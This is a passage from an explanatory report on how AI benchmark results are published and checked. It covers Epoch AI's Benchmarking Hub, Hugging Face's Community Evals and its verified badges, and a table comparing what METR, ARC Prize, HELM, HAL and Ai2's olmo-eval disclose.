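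Evaluators without early access can't begin until the model is public, so the developer's score may be the only one available at launch. Some outside programmes never measure certain models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

Repeating someone else's test also brings little credit, since a result that matches the original is unlikely to attract attention. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as something everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. They offer co-authorship to people who contribute substantially to the database, which rewards sharing results but doesn't specifically reward checking them.

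*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that the field already repeats too many evaluations. A developer pays for a test, then an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each pay for part of it again. This seems to contradict the finding that 98.2% of combinations have one reporter, but both could be true if most repeated runs stay private or appear only as a number in a PDF. The article doesn't count such reruns. It proposes reusing published outputs, which would save money on re-analysis, but a provider fault or an unlucky result can't be detected from the outputs of a single run, so some of the savings would have to go towards new runs.

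### How Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub publishes a result

Epoch AI opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 and rebuilt it three months later. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that the organisation stores the prompt, reply and mark for every question. Readers can open these records in Inspect's log viewer, which also shows token counts and how the scorer reached each mark.

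This record has gaps. Epoch AI withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, because of a copyright question, and for FrontierMath it shows only the public problems. It links to the source of any results it collects from other leaderboards, but it didn't run those tests and knows less about them.

For its own question tests, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and an empty system message, and asks the model to reason before answering. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. The error bars on the main chart show one standard error either way, so they cover the true value only about 68% of the time and are not 95% intervals.

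Epoch AI also publishes code that is the same as, or very close to, the code it ran. Its internal system links every evaluation to the exact version of the code. In February 2025, Epoch AI planned to make those links public soon, and its later FAQ still describes this as a plan. Until the links are public, an outsider who gets a different score can't completely rule out a small difference in code as the cause.

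Epoch AI's published prompt for FrontierMath includes the rules for submitting an answer as a Python function. A model may use up to a million tokens, and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Anyone can use this setup on the public problems. A changelog records the June 2026 corrections, and the first version is still available for comparison.

Anyone can download the Hub's data and reuse it with attribution. Philanthropic grants and donations fund most of this work, though Epoch AI also accepts dedicated grants and commissions for particular benchmarks, such as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

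### Scores on Hugging Face's model pages

In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which collects benchmark scores from tests that others run. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), a benchmark's owner registers its dataset by adding a file that specifies how to run the test. The dataset's page then displays a leaderboard of the scores people report for models hosted on the site.

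Each score is stored in a small file with the model. The developer can add a score, and anyone else can propose one through a pull request, a public suggestion to change the model's files. The score then appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that creates these files from records in the shared database. The tool first checks for existing scores and flags any conflict, and each new score links to its full record. It handles four benchmarks so far and skips models that have no page on Hugging Face, which excludes many commercial systems.

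Submissions are transparent and versioned, as InfoQ says, because Hugging Face's version-control system records every change. InfoQ also calls them reproducible, but that depends on the submitter. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the only required fields are the dataset, the task and the score, while notes on the setup and a link to the transcripts are optional. If the submitter leaves out the date, the site uses the upload date, which could make an old result look new.

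Hugging Face uses badges to show where a score came from. A "verified" badge means the score has a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect. This makes a score much harder to invent, but it doesn't show that a second party repeated the test, that the items were sound or that the settings suited the model. A "community" badge means that someone proposed the score in a pull request that the model's owner hasn't merged.

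The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Every Eval Ever, uses "verified" differently on the Evaluation Cards site. The coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that a result gets this mark when an organisation submits it through its official Hugging Face account. The mark confirms who submitted the result, so a developer could receive it for a score that nobody else has rerun.

Model owners can also close a pull request or hide a score in their own repository, as the EvalEval Coalition notes. This helps them deal with spam and mistakes, but it also lets them hide an accurate rerun that makes their model look worse. Anyone who submits a critical result should therefore keep the full record somewhere the model's owner doesn't control, such as the Every Eval Ever database.

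### The main programmes compared

Some of these programmes run tests themselves, while Ai2's olmo-eval is software for others to use and Community Evals is a place to publish.

| Programme | Method and code | Items | Transcripts | Analysis data | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | Settings and near-identical task code | Varies; 12 of 338 public in FrontierMath | Most of its own runs, except MATH Level 5 and private FrontierMath problems | Downloadable scores; marks for each question where logs are public | Changelog for FrontierMath, with the old version kept |
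| METR | Method and analysis code | 34 of 228 tasks | Withheld for private tasks | Marks and details of runs | Dated list of updates |
| ARC Prize | Testing policy and code | Public sets only; 25 of 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 | Outputs on public tasks | Scores and costs for public tasks | New versions of the benchmark |
| HELM | Method and code | Mostly public datasets | Prompts and outputs | Marks for each item | Numbered software versions |
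| HAL | Method and shared harness | Mostly public benchmarks | All logs, encrypted with a public key | Accuracy and cost | Removed a scaffold that leaked answers |
| Ai2's olmo-eval | Method and code | Public benchmarks and users' own | Users decide | Standard format; users decide whether to publish | No log in the launch announcement |
| Community Evals | Benchmark specification; notes on each run optional | Datasets on Hugging Face, some with restricted access | Optional link | Scores; marks for each item optional | History of every file change |

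HELM and HAL offer the most material for a complete rerun, but an open programme can still fall out of date. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HAL has stopped adding models while it works on reliability.

Some entries under corrections are more informative than others. A new version number shows that something changed, but not whether an earlier score was wrong. METR's list gives the date of its regularisation correction, and its site still offers results from both versions of the task suite. Having both makes it easier for readers to separate the effect of new tasks from a real change in the models than if METR had replaced the old numbers.

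The programmes also differ in who runs and funds them. METR and Ai2 are non-profits, HELM comes from Stanford, and university researchers lead HAL. Epoch AI and ARC Prize take money from AI companies as well as other donors. Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the models on its leaderboards, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with their developers.
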